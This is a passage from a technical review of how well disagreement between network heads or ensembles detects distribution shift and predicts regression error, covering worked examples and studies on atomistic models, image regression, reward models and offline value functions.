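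*How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) seems to contradict this by proving that certain very wide networks approach a linear function along any straight line from the origin, so their predictions need not settle on a constant. But that result concerns inputs that move ever further along a line, whereas blurring a photograph keeps its pixel values within their usual range. Linear extrapolation also does not guarantee that the heads disagree, as the corridor example showed.

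Wizgall and colleagues give a formula for the error that disagreement misses in such cases. For squared error, the expected error of a prediction, apart from label noise, is the variance among the functions that remain plausible given the data, plus the squared gap between the prediction and their average. If the plausible distances are 7, 9 and 11 m, all equally likely, and both heads predict 4 m, the variance is 2.7 m² and the squared gap is 25 m². Disagreement can at best estimate the variance. In their benchmark, the uncertainty estimates of all 17 methods tracked the variance more closely than the total expected error.

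One remedy is to have the heads also predict a standard deviation, which tends to rise towards the spread of all the labels when the features shrink. Another is to give each head a fixed random function of the raw input, which does not shrink with the features. A distance-preserving extractor also limits the problem, since it cannot map many different inputs to nearly the same point.

### Familiar inputs in new proportions

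Suppose again that the robot's share of time in the kitchen rises from a fifth to four fifths, and that nothing has been moved. The heads disagree by 0.3 m on every kitchen reading and by 0.1 m elsewhere. No single reading is unusual, but the average disagreement rises from 0.14 m to 0.26 m. With 100 independent readings, chance would move the average by only about 0.008 m, so the change would be unmistakable. But consecutive readings are not independent, because the robot may spend 100 readings in the kitchen on an ordinary morning. The comparison therefore has to cover many visits to each room.

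These scores would also distinguish afternoon from morning readings with an AUROC of 0.80. A published AUROC of that size therefore does not prove that a detector can identify unfamiliar inputs, unless the test inputs lie outside the source support. If the kitchen had the lower disagreement, the AUROC would be 0.20, and afternoon readings would look more familiar than morning ones. If both rooms had the same disagreement, neither the average nor the AUROC would show a difference between morning and afternoon.

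A classifier trained to tell source inputs from target inputs has a related problem. Kang and colleagues measured the size of a shift by averaging the probability that such a classifier gives each target input of coming from the target. They warn that this average can be high even if the target is only a selection of source inputs that the network handles well. In the kitchen example, the average for an ideal classifier would be 0.68, compared with 0.5 for no shift.

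Such a shift can matter if the errors vary by position. If predictions are worse in the kitchen, the robot's average error rises in the afternoon, even though the error at each position stays the same. An engineer can estimate the new average by reweighting the errors on held-out source readings.

### Rare places and noisy labels

False alarms on source inputs arise where the heads have few examples or noisy labels. Suppose each head predicts, for every place in the flat, the average label of its own examples from that place. With n examples per head and label noise of standard deviation σ, each prediction has variance σ²/n. The root-mean-square disagreement over many pairs of heads is therefore σ·√(2/n):

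| Place | Label noise | Examples per head | Disagreement | Disagreement ÷ noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | 0.5 m | 1,000 | 0.02 m | 0.04 |
| Behind the washing machine | 0.5 m | 4 | 0.35 m | 0.71 |
| Two spots with identical readings | 2 m | 8 | 1.00 m | 0.50 |
| The same two spots, more data | 2 m | 800 | 0.10 m | 0.05 |

The two spots are the earlier ones, 1 m and 5 m from the wall, where heads with unlimited data would agree. With eight examples each, one head may by chance get mostly examples from the near spot and the other mostly examples from the far one. If the averages are normally distributed and the threshold is 0.5 m, 62% of pairs would flag every reading from these spots, compared with 16% for the place behind the washing machine.

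Dividing the disagreement by the label noise, as in the last column, leaves √(2/n), which depends only on how much data there is. This removes the extra disagreement that noise causes, but not the false alarms in regions with few examples, which only more examples from those regions would remove.

Label noise and ignorance are hard to separate even in principle, because noisier labels leave more functions plausible. In the benchmark of Wizgall and colleagues, the true variance among plausible functions had an average rank correlation of 0.42 with the true label noise. Even a perfect measure of ignorance would therefore tend to be higher where the labels are noisy. A deep ensemble's estimates of the two quantities had a correlation of 0.36, which is no higher than the correlation between their true values.

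Classifiers have a similar problem with ambiguous images, and more data does not fix it. Li and colleagues studied ImageNet photographs that show several objects and so have more than one correct label. Scores based on the network's uncertainty separated these source images from outside images with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

### One threshold for outputs of different sizes

The typical disagreement may also vary with the size of the output. Suppose a robot works in a warehouse 50 m long, with the radio receiver at one end, and half of all readings come from each end. On source readings, the disagreement is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1 m near the receiver and 2 m at the far end. On source-dissimilar readings, the standard deviation is three times as large in both places.

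A single threshold that flags 5% of source readings has to be 3.29 m. The alternative is to divide each disagreement by its usual size at that end and flag results above 1.96:

| Rule | Source flagged, near end | Source flagged, far end | Outside flagged, near end | Outside flagged, far end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single threshold | 0% | 10% | 0% | 58% |
| Rescaled | 5% | 5% | 51% | 51% |

The single threshold misses every reading from outside the source distribution near the receiver, and all its false alarms occur at the far end of the range. Rescaling raises the overall detection rate from 29% to 51% at the same false-alarm rate.

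If errors grow in proportion to a positive label, training the heads on the logarithm of the label automatically rescales their disagreement. On the log scale, predictions of 2.0 and 2.1 m differ by as much as predictions of 40 and 42 m. Otherwise, the engineer can use held-out source data to estimate the usual disagreement for each range of predictions.

This works only if the prediction indicates the right range. Suppose the heads predict 38.5 m and 41.5 m for an unfamiliar reading near the receiver. The disagreement of 3 m is 30 times the usual size near the receiver but only 1.5 times the usual size at the far end, where the predictions place the reading, so the rescaled rule accepts it.

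Dividing the disagreement by a standard deviation that the heads predict can also hide a shift. Kang and colleagues found that predicted standard deviations tend to rise on unfamiliar inputs. If the disagreement rises from 0.1 m to 0.6 m while the predicted standard deviation rises from 0.5 m to 3 m, the ratio stays at 0.2 and doesn't reveal the shift. Using noise estimates from similar source inputs avoids this problem, but only if the features can still be used to identify those inputs.

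### Whether origin or error should count

An input can be far from the source distribution and still get a good prediction. Van Amersfoort and colleagues give the example of the input (1, 1000) and argue that the right response depends on what the second variable means. A value of 1,000 should raise an alarm if the variable is a medical measurement, but the network can rightly ignore it if the variable is the temperature on a distant planet. Forcing the extractor to preserve every difference between inputs can make accurate prediction harder, because the network then also has to represent irrelevant changes.

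The opposite also happens, as with the two indistinguishable spots. Four invented readings show how much the grading of a detector depends on the choice:

| Reading | Origin | Disagreement | Error of the average prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary kitchen reading | Source | 0.1 m | 0.1 m |
| One of two indistinguishable spots | Source | 0.2 m | 2.0 m |
| Changed sensor value that does not affect position | Outside | 1.5 m | 0.1 m |
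| Reading beside a new cabinet | Outside | 1.9 m | 3.0 m |

The disagreement detects outside readings with an AUROC of 1, but errors above 1 m with an AUROC of 0.75, because it is higher for the harmless change than for the indistinguishable spot.

Li and colleagues argue that model uncertainty is the wrong quantity for detecting outside inputs, because it concerns which label is right, not whether the input comes from another distribution. In their view, better uncertainty estimates do not solve this problem, as their experiment with growing training sets illustrated. They add that designers build networks to give the same answer under harmless changes, such as shifting an object within a picture, so using a network's outputs to detect covariate shift works against that design.

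The conflict appears in their experiments, where training a classifier to be uncertain on a collection of outside images improved the detection of most kinds of new classes but reduced accuracy on images with covariate shift by more than 10%. They advise deciding first whether the system should cope with a shift or report it. For reporting, they want methods that estimate the probability that an input comes from a different distribution. They concede that an extra "anything else" class works only if its training examples resemble the outside inputs that will occur.

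The wine experiment supports part of this argument. When red and white wines were equally far from the training data, the two methods that tracked true uncertainty best in the main benchmark were close to chance at detecting red wine. Wizgall and colleagues conclude that a detection test cannot show how good an uncertainty estimate is. An estimate with a poor AUROC for detecting an input's origin may therefore still be useful for predicting errors.

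Others reply that a detector should be judged by the errors it prevents, since preventing errors is its purpose. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, treat detection as a way to flag confident but wrong predictions. They rank scores by the errors that remain among accepted predictions as the system accepts more or fewer of them. Simple scores based on class probabilities were best at catching ordinary mistakes. On convolutional networks, scores based on the geometry of the features became more competitive as the shift grew. The scores' performance also depended on how tightly each class's features clustered, so Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier could use this clustering to recommend detectors for a new network without any outside data.

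Their tests use image classifiers, which are always wrong about images from a class they do not know. In regression under covariate shift, a model can be accurate on an input from outside the source distribution and inaccurate on one from inside it, so the choice of measure matters more.

Van Amersfoort and colleagues tested DUE on regression by measuring its prediction error. They used it to predict how much individual infants would benefit from a health programme, and passed the most uncertain 10% of cases to an expert. The root-mean-square error on the remaining cases was 0.48, compared with 0.91 when they passed on a random 10%. In a version with covariate shift, where they passed on half the cases, the error was 1.05 when they chose cases by uncertainty and 1.63 when they chose at random. DUE's uncertainty was thus useful whether or not the infants with the most uncertain predictions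 came from outside the source distribution.

A third position is to tolerate some shifts and flag others. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking the Discriminative Axis*, applied the same corruption, such as fog or noise, to images of known and unknown classes and tested whether detectors flagged only the unknown classes. Detectors that relied on statistics of the training data fell to an AUROC of about 0.5. Their method, DART, updates its average features for the known and unknown classes as conditions change, and improved AUROC by at least 9 percentage points over earlier methods. Regression has no unknown classes, so an engineer would have to define harmful shifts another way, most naturally by the error they cause.

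Error is the easier standard to justify for two regression heads, because a large disagreement proves that at least one head is wrong but doesn't show where the input came from. By that standard, an alarm behind the washing machine can be correct even though the reading comes from the source. Origin matters more to an engineer deciding whether the flat has changed enough to need a new survey. That engineer would want an alarm for a harmless change in a sensor, but not for the two indistinguishable spots.

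## Measured performance on regression tasks

If disagreement is judged against prediction error, it has to rise with that error. Beck, Simko and colleagues (2025) tested whether it does in *Multi-head committees enable direct uncertainty prediction for atomistic foundation models*, both for regression heads on one extractor and for separate networks. They report correlations with error, not AUROC or FPR95, so their results are only indirect evidence about detecting shifted inputs.

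### Eight heads on one description of the atoms

Their networks predict the energy of a group of atoms, and the force on each atom, from the atoms' positions. The labels come from slow quantum-mechanical calculations. The extractor, a published architecture called MACE, turns each atom's surroundings into a vector of features. A head turns each vector into an energy, adds up the energies of all the atoms, and gets the forces by differentiating the total with respect to the positions. The score is the standard deviation of the predictions of eight heads. (For two heads this would be half their disagreement.)

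Computing eight energies takes hardly more time than computing one. Force disagreement takes longer, because the program has to differentiate each head's energy separately.

Beck and colleagues divided the training data among the heads in two ways. In the separate version, each head gets its own eighth of the data. In the overlapping version, each gets a random 80%, so two heads have on average 64% of all the examples in common. The leverage calculation for linear heads suggests how much this matters. With n examples in total, the variance of the difference between two heads is proportional to

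8/n + 8/n = 16/n for separate eighths, and

1.25/n + 1.25/n − 2/n = 0.5/n for overlapping samples.

The subtracted term comes from the shared training examples, whose noise affects both heads alike. Heads trained on separate data should therefore disagree √32 (about 5.7) times as strongly.

Before comparing scores with errors, Beck and colleagues multiplied each committee's scores by a factor that matched them to the errors on held-out source data. The factor was considerably larger for the overlapping heads than for the separate ones, and smallest for the independent networks. This difference does not harm detection if the engineer sets the threshold on held-out source data.

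### Hotter molecules and quantum water

The first test used 3BPA, a drug-like molecule with two rings joined by flexible bonds. The training data came from simulations at 300 K and the test data from simulations at 1200 K. In a spring-like bond, the variance of an atom's displacement is proportional to temperature, so the atoms move about twice as far from their resting positions at 1200 K. Any arrangement of the atoms has some probability at 300 K, so the unusual test inputs are within the source support but have low source density.

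Force errors rose with disagreement, and no atom with a low disagreement score had a large error. Disagreement between the shared heads indicated force error almost as well as disagreement among eight independent networks, although the independent networks made more accurate predictions. The relationship between disagreement and error was weaker for energies in all three committees.

The second test used liquid water. Beck and colleagues trained on 111 snapshots of 64 molecules, simulated with classical nuclei. They tested on 500 more classical snapshots and 500 with quantum nuclei, which spread out more and so stretch the bonds further. Both the shared heads and the independent networks had much larger force errors on the quantum snapshots. On these snapshots, the shared heads' disagreement correlated more strongly with error than the independent networks' did, but the shared heads also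 made more large errors on single atoms. Beck and colleagues did not rank all 1,000 test snapshots by disagreement, which would have given an AUROC for detecting the shift.

### What a correlation of 0.37 means

The third test covered ten small organic molecules, with 50 training structures and 1,000 test structures for each. The correlation between energy disagreement and energy error was 0.37 for the independent networks, 0.37 for heads with separate data and 0.29 for heads with overlapping data.

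These correlations look poor, but even a perfect uncertainty estimate would not reach 1, because it gives the typical size of an error and not the error itself. Suppose the error at each input is normally distributed around zero with standard deviation s, and the score equals s exactly. Let c be the standard deviation of s across inputs, divided by its mean. The correlation between the score and the absolute error is then about

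0.80·c / √(c² + 0.36).

If the typical error s varies by 30% of its mean, even a perfect score has a correlation of only 0.36, and if s varies by 10%, the correlation is 0.13. However much s varies, the correlation cannot exceed 0.80. This may explain why the energy correlation on 3BPA was near zero at 300 K and moderate at 1200 K. The structures at 300 K resemble one another, so their typical errors may hardly differ.

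The formula also suggests that forces have an advantage. Beck and colleagues combine the force errors in three directions into one root mean square per atom, which averages out some of the chance variation. If the three errors are independent and equally large on average, a variation of 30% gives a correlation of 0.56 instead of 0.36. Part of the gap between forces and energies may therefore come from this averaging. The fall from 0.37 to 0.29 is harder to explain this way, since both figures are for energies of the same molecules. That fall suggests that overlapping data make the score less informative.

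Benzene, the simplest of the ten molecules, had the lowest force correlations but the highest values on another measure, which compares the score with a single typical error for all inputs. Errors on benzene are much smaller than on the other molecules, so a typical error for the whole dataset describes benzene badly, and even a rough score is a large improvement. A score with a low correlation within one kind of input can therefore still be useful across several kinds.

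### An unknown molecule and a frozen extractor

Beck and colleagues also tested the networks on molecules left out of the training data, removing ethanol, paracetamol and uracil one at a time. Disagreement still correlated with error, but after scaling it understated most of the errors. In uracil, it understated them most for the carbon atoms in the ring. Other molecules in the training data also have carbon rings, so the surroundings of these atoms probably resembled ones in the training data. However, uracil is the only one of the ten molecules with nitrogen in its ring, and Beck and colleagues suspect that this caused the large errors. Uracil as a whole lay outside the source support, but parts of it resembled source data, so the heads made similar wrong predictions.

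The last test used MACE-MP-0b, a large model pretrained on data containing 146,000 crystal structures. Beck and colleagues froze its extractor and added eight heads with a total of about 15,000 parameters, less than 0.2% of the model. They chose 8,000 structures for training by repeatedly adding those with the largest force disagreement, and gave each head 1,000 of them. Training took 37 hours on one processor, compared with 2,600 processor-hours for the original model.

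On structures from another collection, disagreement again correlated with force error, but less strongly than for the custom-made networks. Low disagreement occasionally accompanied a large error, most clearly on crystals that were in the extractor's original training data but not in the new heads' training data. The published correlations also exclude 764 force components and 18 energies, 0.019% of the data from the other collection, for which the original model's error was above a fixed limit. Beck and colleagues removed them because a few huge errors would dominate the correlation, but these are the errors that are most important for a detector of bad predictions to catch.

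They also fine-tuned eight copies of the whole model with the same data and total computation. Disagreement among the copies still correlated adequately with error, but their prediction error was about four times that of the original model. The shared extractor was clearly better with a fixed budget, but each copy received only an eighth of the training steps, so a larger budget might change this result.

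### Interval coverage on image data

*How Reliable is Your Regression Model's Uncertainty Under Real-World Distribution Shifts?* (Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schön, 2023) measures interval coverage, the share of inputs for which a predicted interval contains the true label. It uses twelve datasets of small images, ten of which have a shift between training and test data. Its ensembles consist of five separate networks, so the results do not directly apply to heads that share one extractor. The 2026 benchmark by Wizgall and colleagues covers more methods, but the 2023 study includes a test in which the model may decline to answer, which is similar to detecting inputs outside the source distribution.

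Each of the five networks predicts a mean and a variance. The ensemble's interval depends on the average predicted variance plus the variance among the means. Gustafsson and colleagues then adjust the width of all intervals by a constant so that they cover exactly 90% of held-out source images.

One task is to count cells in synthetic microscope images. The training images show 51 to 150 cells and the test images 1 to 200, so source-dissimilar images here have counts outside the training range. Interval coverage was 90% without the shift and about 59% with it. If the test images are spread evenly over the counts, half lie outside the training range. Assuming 90% coverage on the other half, the intervals contained the true count for only about 27% of the images outside the range.

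The form of the adjustment may have contributed to this. Suppose the predictions of five networks that estimate a robot's position have a standard deviation of 0.1 m on every source reading and 1 m on a shifted one. A 90% interval based on the normal distribution then extends 0.16 m to each side on source readings. If 90% coverage there requires 0.5 m, adding a constant 0.34 m to each side extends the shifted reading's interval to 1.98 m. Multiplying by a constant, as Beck and colleagues do, would extend it to 5 m.

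Gustafsson and colleagues also built intervals from disagreement alone, without predicted variances. On the shifted cell images, these intervals contained 50% of the true counts, compared with 55% for constant-width intervals around a single network's prediction. Their coverage was lower partly because the ensemble was more accurate on source images, which made its intervals there narrower, at 10 cells on average compared with 14. Across all ten shifts, the disagreement intervals had higher coverage than the constant-width intervals in six and lower coverage in four.

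### Disagreement against feature density

In the tests with rejection, the model answers only if an uncertainty score is below a threshold that accepts 95% of held-out source images. One score is the variance among the five predicted means. Another is based on feature density, measured under a mixture of four Gaussians fitted to the features of the training images. The model rejects an image whose features have low density. With a single Gaussian, this would mean rejecting images with a large Mahalanobis distance.

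The shares of test images rejected make it possible to estimate detection rates. For example, the ensemble variance accepted 74.5% of the shifted cell images. If half of these test images are source-like and the score accepts 95% of them, it must also have accepted 54% of the outside images. It therefore caught 46% of them. The same calculation for all four synthetic shifts, with labels spread evenly over the test range, gives:

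| Task | Labels missing from training | Outside images caught, ensemble variance | Outside images caught, feature density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting cells | both ends | 46% | 88% |
| Counting cells | the middle | 12% | 96% |
| Angle of a chair | both ends | 58% | 95% |
| Angle of a chair | the middle | 59% | 95% |

(The feature density is averaged over the same five networks.)

In the second row, disagreement failed as a detector. The training images showed fewer than 50 or more than 150 cells, and the networks mostly agreed on images in between. But coverage over all test images was 71%, so the intervals must have missed about half of the images in the gap. Networks that fit the data on both sides of a gap may interpolate across it in similar ways, much as the two heads in the corridor extrapolated along the same line.

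On the real datasets, where the shifts do not divide the images neatly into familiar and unfamiliar, neither score helped much. The table gives coverage for the ensemble, with the share of images answered in brackets:

| Task and shift | No rejection | Ensemble variance | Feature density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wealth from satellite images, other countries | 87% | 85% (87%) | 87% (94%) |
| Heart volume, other phase of the heartbeat | 80% | 76% (69%) | 80% (65%) |
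| Brain tumour size, other scans | 87% | 88% (98%) | 87% (99%) |
| Skin lesion size, another country | 82% | 82% (78%) | 83% (84%) |
| Area of cell nuclei, another hospital | 55% | 56% (95%) | 55% (88%) |
| Area of buildings, another continent | 81% | 84% (57%) | 85% (69%) |

Across ten cases, including the synthetic shifts, feature density gave higher coverage than ensemble variance in eight, and the difference in the other two was less than half a percentage point. It also let the model make predictions more often on the wealth, skin and building images.

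Rejecting inputs did little to improve coverage on the heart images. Gustafsson and colleagues trained on images taken at the end of a contraction, when the left ventricle is small, and tested on images taken just before one. A single network with the feature-density score rejected 29% of the test images, but coverage on the rest rose only from 73% to 75%. The ensemble variance rejected 31%, and coverage fell from 80% to 76%. The intervals for the rejected images must therefore have contained the true value about 87% of the time.

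Variance among the networks also widens the interval, so rejecting by variance tends to remove the images with the widest intervals, which are the easiest to cover. Coverage after rejection therefore understates how well ensemble variance finds large errors, and it does not show that the rejected predictions were more accurate. The estimated detection rates on the synthetic shifts do not have this problem, because they depend only on which images the score rejected.

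A third score, which Gustafsson and colleagues tried only with single networks, is the average distance from an image's features to those of the ten nearest training images. On the cell images with both ends missing, it gave 86% coverage with 57% of the images answered, while feature density gave 89% coverage with 54% answered. On the building images, it lowered coverage from 70% to 65%, while feature density raised it to 77%. In one of the classifier experiments on head diversity, nearest-neighbour distance beat every set of heads, so the best score may depend on the task and the features.

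Feature density does not need an ensemble. On the cell images, a single network with this score did as well as five.

### Reward heads on a language model

A reward model predicts how much people would like a response to a prompt, and developers use it to train language models. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares several ways to estimate the uncertainty of these predictions. One method puts twenty small heads on a frozen language model. Another trains eight adapters, each of which slightly changes all layers of the model and so acts as a separate extractor. The study measures the methods' accuracy and calibration but does not test whether they detect inputs outside the source distribution.

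The training data consist of pairs of responses, each labelled with the one that people preferred, so the usual loss depends only on the difference between two rewards. Two heads can therefore fit the data equally well and still disagree about the rewards. Suppose one head gives two responses rewards of 2 and 1, and another gives them 7 and 6. Both predict the same preference with the same probability, but they disagree by 5 about each response, even on source data. *RewardUQ* therefore adds a penalty that keeps rewards near zero. A second penalty pulls each head towards its own random starting weights, much like the method of Osband and colleagues for linear heads. One could also score how much the heads disagree about the difference between two rewards, and in this example that disagreement is zero.

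One measure of accuracy is a ranking score that gives credit for confident correct predictions and penalizes confident wrong ones. A prediction is confident if the intervals for the two rewards do not overlap. No method had the best ranking score in every setting. The twenty heads did worse than the adapters on a general-purpose language model, but they improved significantly on a model that its developers had already tuned on about 26 million preference pairs. This fits the finding that extra heads help classifiers only if the extractor produces good features. The adapters also learn better features for the task, so their advantage may not come from greater diversity.

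The method with the best ranking score in most settings uses a single linear head. It computes the uncertainty of a response with features z as

√(zᵀH⁻¹z),

where H adds up the products of feature differences over all training pairs, plus a ridge penalty. This is the square root of a leverage, which a single pair of linear heads estimates only roughly. The twenty heads did better on only one of the three training datasets. Calibration hardly separated the methods, with an average error typically below 0.1 for all of them, although the twenty heads' intervals became much less reliable on the largest general-purpose model.

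### Value functions learned from recordings

In offline reinforcement learning, a program learns to act from a fixed set of recordings, without trying anything new. Its value function is a regressor that predicts the total future reward after an action. The training label is the recorded reward for one step plus the value function's own prediction for the next step. A program that picks the action with the highest predicted value tends to pick unfamiliar actions whose value it overestimates. A common remedy is to train several value functions and subtract a multiple of the standard deviation of their predictions from the predicted value.

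*Why So Pessimistic?* (2022) shows that this can fail if the networks share labels, even if they share no layers. The paper compares networks that each compute labels from their own predictions with networks that all learn from the same cautious labels. In 221 of 1,000 simulated runs with linear models, shared labels turned the intended penalty into a bonus for at least one action. When a simulated four-legged robot had to cross a maze, shared labels failed completely with both 4 and 64 networks. With separate labels, the average score on one large maze was 47 with 4 networks and 73 with 64. These scores measure success at the task rather than detection, but they suggest that value heads on one extractor should each have their own labels.

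*Universal Value-Function Uncertainties* (Zanger, Weltevrede and colleagues, 2025) compares a network that has several heads on shared layers to ensembles of separate value functions. Each head learns to imitate a fixed random network from rewards generated by that network, and the score is the head's remaining squared error. This score is closely related to disagreement between value heads, though not the same. Zanger and colleagues prove that, for infinitely wide networks, half the mean squared error over M heads has the same distribution as the variance among M + 1 separate value functions. With M = 1, the squared error of one head is distributed like the squared disagreement of two separate networks.

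The result also implies that the score from a small ensemble is noisy. Over repeated training runs, the standard deviation of the score at one input is √(2/(M − 1)) times its mean, where M is the number of networks. That is 141% for two networks, 100% for three, 38% for 15 and 24% for 35.

In the experiment, an agent had to walk to a door of a given colour in a small grid world. The recordings came from a policy that systematically failed in some cases, for example with doors on the north wall. Before each run, the agent could reject some of the tasks, and then had to attempt one of the rest. On the largest grid, the average rewards were:

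| How the agent chose what to reject | Average reward |
|---|---|
| At random | 3.39 |
| 3 separate networks | 4.64 |
| 15 separate networks | 6.09 |
| 35 separate networks | 6.53 |
| One network with several heads | 6.72 |

The 90% confidence intervals of the last two rows overlap, so the multi-headed network did about as well as 35 separate ones. The comparison does not isolate the effect of sharing layers, because the score also changed. Ordinary novelty detection would not have been enough, because the recordings included most combinations of grid and task but lacked data on how a better policy would perform. The agent therefore needed an estimate of how uncertain the later steps were, even when its starting position resembled those in the recordings.
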